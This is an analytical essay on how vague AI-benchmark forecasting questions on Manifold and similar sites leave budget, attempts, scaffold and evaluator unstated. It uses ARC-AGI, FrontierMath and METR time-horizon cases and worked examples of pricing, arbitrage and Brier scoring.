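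Each row below gives two results on one test, with a wide gap between them. If a question's threshold fell in that gap, the answer would depend on a condition that many questions omit.

| Condition left open | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per task | GPT-5.3 Codex, cyber horizon: 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours with 10 million |
| Number of attempts | Humanity's Last Exam: 42% with one long run | 61% with the best of ten short ones |
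| Scaffold | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: under 1 hour in Codex | 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold |
| Who ran the test | o3 on FrontierMath: about 19% in Epoch AI's tests | about 25% in OpenAI's |
| Cost limit | o3 on ARC-AGI: 75.7% within the limit | 87.5% above it |

Effort settings raise the same problem as token caps.

### ARC-AGI after o3

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI puzzles and tested a preview version of o3 at two levels of computation, on a public set of tasks and on a smaller, mostly private set.

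| Tasks | Samples per task | Total tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a cost limit of $10,000, so the 75.7% score qualified but the 87.5% score, which took about 172 times as much computation, did not.

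Traders on Manifold bet on the question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, whose first date was January 1, 2025. Greenblatt, who wrote the question, had promised a restriction "roughly in line with" the $10,000 limit, but added that it was unclear how to treat private models without a known price. The preview of o3 was such a model, but it caused no real dispute. Its more expensive run used 9.5 billion tokens, which would have cost more than $10,000 at any plausible price, and its cheaper run missed the threshold by about two points. The first date resolved NO. One trader, who had bought YES before reading the detailed terms, sold at a loss.

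If the cheaper run had scored 85%, the answer would have depended on an estimated price that kept changing. Willison (2024) recorded the run's cost as $6,677 in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of a more expensive model, o1-pro, which raised the estimate to $66,772. In December 2025, it adopted o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. Its table still shows the old amount for this run, but 111 million tokens at the new price cost about $8,900. The run was therefore under the limit, then far over it, then under it again. At o1-pro's price, even the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000.

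A token limit isn't affected by price changes, but forecasters can still misjudge how strict it is. Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, which resolved YES, required a model to match o3's best scores on three benchmarks with an average of at most one million reasoning tokens per question. The description gave o3's usage on ARC-AGI as 5.7 billion tokens per task, but that was the total for 100 tasks, so o3 had used 57 million per task. Traders who trusted the description would have thought the question required a 5,700-fold reduction in tokens on ARC-AGI, when a 57-fold reduction was enough.

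A question's title can also omit a limit that applies. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* was about the winner of a contest for open-source entries, each with about $50 of computation. One trader thought the title and description might not match and asked whether a commercial model at any cost would count. Another explained that it would not, and the question resolved NO. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* had similar restrictions because the prize banned closed models, but its short criteria stated only a score of 85% on the private set.

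The closest thing to an open dispute is over whether scores achieved with scaffolds should count. After trading began in Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, someone reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the public puzzles with a fairly simple scaffold. The question's author worried that it would become a race to submit a scaffold for verification and leaned towards counting only plain models, having argued the opposite in an earlier, similar market. One trader replied that nobody could define a scaffold objectively. By mid-April 2026 the author still had not decided.

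ARC Prize then changed the scoring. It moved the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player and let a model earn up to 115% on a level, which raised scores by about half a point. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was annoyed because people had traded on the old rules. They adopted the new rules anyway, since ARC Prize did not publish scores under the old ones. In Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, one trader sold a NO position because of the change, though they still thought NO was likely.

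### FrontierMath and the mathematics olympiad

The score shown to forecasters and the score used to settle the question sometimes come from different evaluators. In a 2025 survey of AI forecasts, participants saw that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath and predicted the best score at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's tests, which put o3 nearer 18.7%. The median forecast was 40%, almost exactly the official result of 40.7%. If Epoch AI's tests also scored the final model about six points lower than its developer would have, a 40% forecast made with OpenAI's scores in mind was six or seven points too low. Epoch AI mentions the mismatch as a complication and reports no dispute over it.

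FrontierMath has also changed since. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. Higher scores make it easier to reach a fixed threshold such as "FrontierMath Tier 4 >= 80%", one of many one-line items in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. The item doesn't specify a version, evaluator or budget. By mid-2026 it traded at almost 99%, so traders evidently expected it to resolve YES under any reasonable reading.

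Olympiad questions leave more to the judge. One of Cotra's predictions for 2026 was that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after every model had failed problem 6 in 2025. The prediction sets no limit on attempts or spending, and it matters whether a developer may generate a thousand proofs and submit the best. Cotra's general rule, roughly what a person would charge for the same task, is hard to apply here because most people could not solve such a problem at any price. When Planned Obsolescence scored the predictions, Cotra consulted AI models on some of them. The wording of the olympiad prediction is open to dispute, but there is no documented dispute over it.

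### METR's time horizon

Most questions about METR's horizon leave the choice of budget to METR. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders could bet on 18 thresholds between 6 and 50 hours. The market uses the longest horizon "as measured by METR, for any AI system", and doesn't specify a task suite, scaffold or spending limit. Thirteen of the thresholds are at 16 hours or above, where METR considered its measurements on the early 2026 suite unreliable. The November suite can measure longer horizons, but the best models score around 40 hours on it, so a small change in method could decide the ">40h" answer.

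The author also allowed early payouts as soon as METR's figure passed a threshold. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and 11 days later, after fixing its regularisation mistake, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Someone could have settled ">12h" and ">14h" during those 11 days. Later models have passed both thresholds, so the final result would have been the same. Kalshi had a dispute of this kind over the audience for the 2025 Oscars. It paid out based on the first figure in the *New York Times* and did not change the result when the paper published a higher one the next day, which upset traders who had bet on the later figure.

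A fixed reading date removes that problem. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* uses the value METR reports on April 30 for models released by the end of February. Its answer ranges are also wide, and one, 8 to 16 hours, contains both figures for Opus 4.6. Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon* has answer ranges only half an hour or an hour wide in the likely range, so a 17% correction would move a nine-hour result down four answers.

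Ratios are even more fragile. Manifold's market *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon* compares two horizons of one model. For Opus 4.6, the published values give a ratio of about 10. When METR instead counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which gives a ratio below 4.5. These ratios fall in different brackets of the market, "10-15" and "<5".

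METR also does not test every model. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon. Manifold's question *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* allows two extra months for METR to report on models released by the question's deadline, which helps when results are late but not when METR never publishes them.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has the most careful criteria. They come from a survey announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the forecasting group behind the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The criteria bar picking the best of several automatically graded attempts, since human engineers cannot do that. They also require "human cost parity", which means the AI's computation may not cost more than the wages of people who do equally well. Extra costs such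 as rented chips count on both sides.

To work out the allowance, the judge ranks the tasks by what it would cost to have a human do them. If the AI solved N% of the tasks, the judge adds up the costs of the cheapest N% and, for each task the AI failed, adds the cost of the most expensive task in that cheapest N%. Suppose ten tasks would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and the AI solves six. The cheapest six cost $2,100 in total, and each of the four failures adds $600, so the AI may spend $4,500 in all.

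This rule would exclude even o3's cheaper result on ARC-AGI, which cost about $26 per task, compared with about $5 for a person. The rule should seldom matter on METR's tasks, because successful runs near the horizon typically cost about 3% of what a human would. But it is harder to check there, because METR doesn't publish costs alongside its horizons, so the judge would have to estimate them from individual runs.

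A new METR suite counts under the criteria if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. The November 2026 suite has longer and more open-ended tasks, so Eli Lifland, the named final judge, may have to decide whether it qualifies. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* is even less clear. It requires the slower trend to last at least four months but doesn't specify which models to compare over that period, and one trader tried to settle the question by going through pairs of releases.

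### What the probability then measures

Suppose a trader thinks a model has a 60% chance of reaching some score at any cost and a 20% chance of reaching it for $10 per task. If q is the chance that the judge accepts an expensive result, the trader's probability for the vague question is

P(YES) = q · 60% + (1 − q) · 20%

With q at one half, that is 40%. Another trader might reach 40% with chances of 45% and 35%, and a reader of the market price could not tell the two apart. If the author then comments that cost doesn't matter, the first trader moves to 60% and the second to 45%, although neither has learned anything about AI.

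Accuracy scores have the same flaw. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, so lower is better. Suppose the model reaches the target score only at high cost and the judge answers NO. A trader with the first set of beliefs and q at 10% forecasts 24% and gets a Brier score of 0.06. A trader with the same beliefs about AI but q at 90% forecasts 56% and gets 0.31.

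The forecast also depends on how the question treats a missing measurement. In a comment on the question with 18 thresholds, someone reported an informal poll of METR staff, with ten to twelve answers per question. On average, they gave a 29% chance that the best horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026 *if* METR still reported a comparable number, and roughly a 60% chance that it would. The forecast should therefore be about 17% if a missing number counts as NO, and 29% if it annuls the question.

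Annulled questions also drop out of the record. The 2025 survey could not score its item on AI persuasion because OpenAI had removed that category from its risk framework, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten regretted that a contest had annulled a question about an AI placing a Starbucks order. Even published results can be revised. Epoch AI raised the survey's final score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

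### One question in three versions

Take the question "Will AI be able to do a month of software work by the end of 2027?" A usable version might count a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours, with one attempt per task, for a public model released by then, as METR reports it on March 31, 2028. The spending can be handled in three ways:

- **Fixed dollars:** the agent may spend at most $100 on any task, at list prices on the day of the run, including helper agents and experiments.
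- **Any cost:** the result counts whatever the runs cost.
- **Several thresholds:** forecasters give separate probabilities for $10, $100, $1,000 and any cost, and a result under one limit also counts for every higher limit.

The last condition puts the probabilities in order:

P($10) ≤ P($100) ≤ P($1,000) ≤ P(any cost)

For example, a forecaster might answer 10%, 35%, 50% and 60% for the four budgets. The gap between the second and third answers implies a 15% chance that the ability will exist by the deadline at a price between $100 and $1,000. If the judge is sure to pick one of these budgets, a forecaster whose answer to the question with no stated budget is below 10% or above 60% is inconsistent.

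In a market, traders can profit when YES costs less at a larger budget than at a smaller one. If YES costs 35 cents at a $10 budget and 30 cents at a $100 budget, a trader can buy YES on the $100 question for 30 cents and NO on the $10 question for 65. The pair costs 95 cents and always pays at least a dollar, because if the $10 question resolves YES, the $100 question does too.

METR does not normally publish horizons at fixed dollar limits, so the first and third versions also need to specify who will measure or estimate those horizons and what happens if nobody does. Otherwise, the questions may be impossible to settle even though they are precise.

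### When simple wording is better

Long criteria also cause problems. People trade before reading them, as happened with the ARC-AGI question, and each added number could be wrong, like the 5.7 billion tokens per task. Astral Codex Ten observes that people in prediction markets obsess over finicky criteria but never cover everything, because nobody can list every possible state of the world. One remedy it mentions is to have language models write out the edge cases.

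In the argument over ARC-AGI-3, one trader wanted to defer entirely to the official leaderboard, arguing that ARC Prize would have good reasons for any exceptions it made. With this approach, the question writer doesn't have to define a scaffold, and the leaderboard's rules can supply a cost limit. But the meaning of the question changes whenever those rules change.

Leaving out the budget does little harm when the model's score has almost stopped rising with spending, when its cost is far below any limit people care about, or when every reading of the question gives the same answer, as with FrontierMath in mid-2026. It does the most harm when a score is close to the threshold and still rising with spending. Even then, the question writer may not need a full budget rule. Adding "at any cost, with one attempt per task" specifies the two conditions that can change a score most, and the writer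 can ask about the price in a second question.
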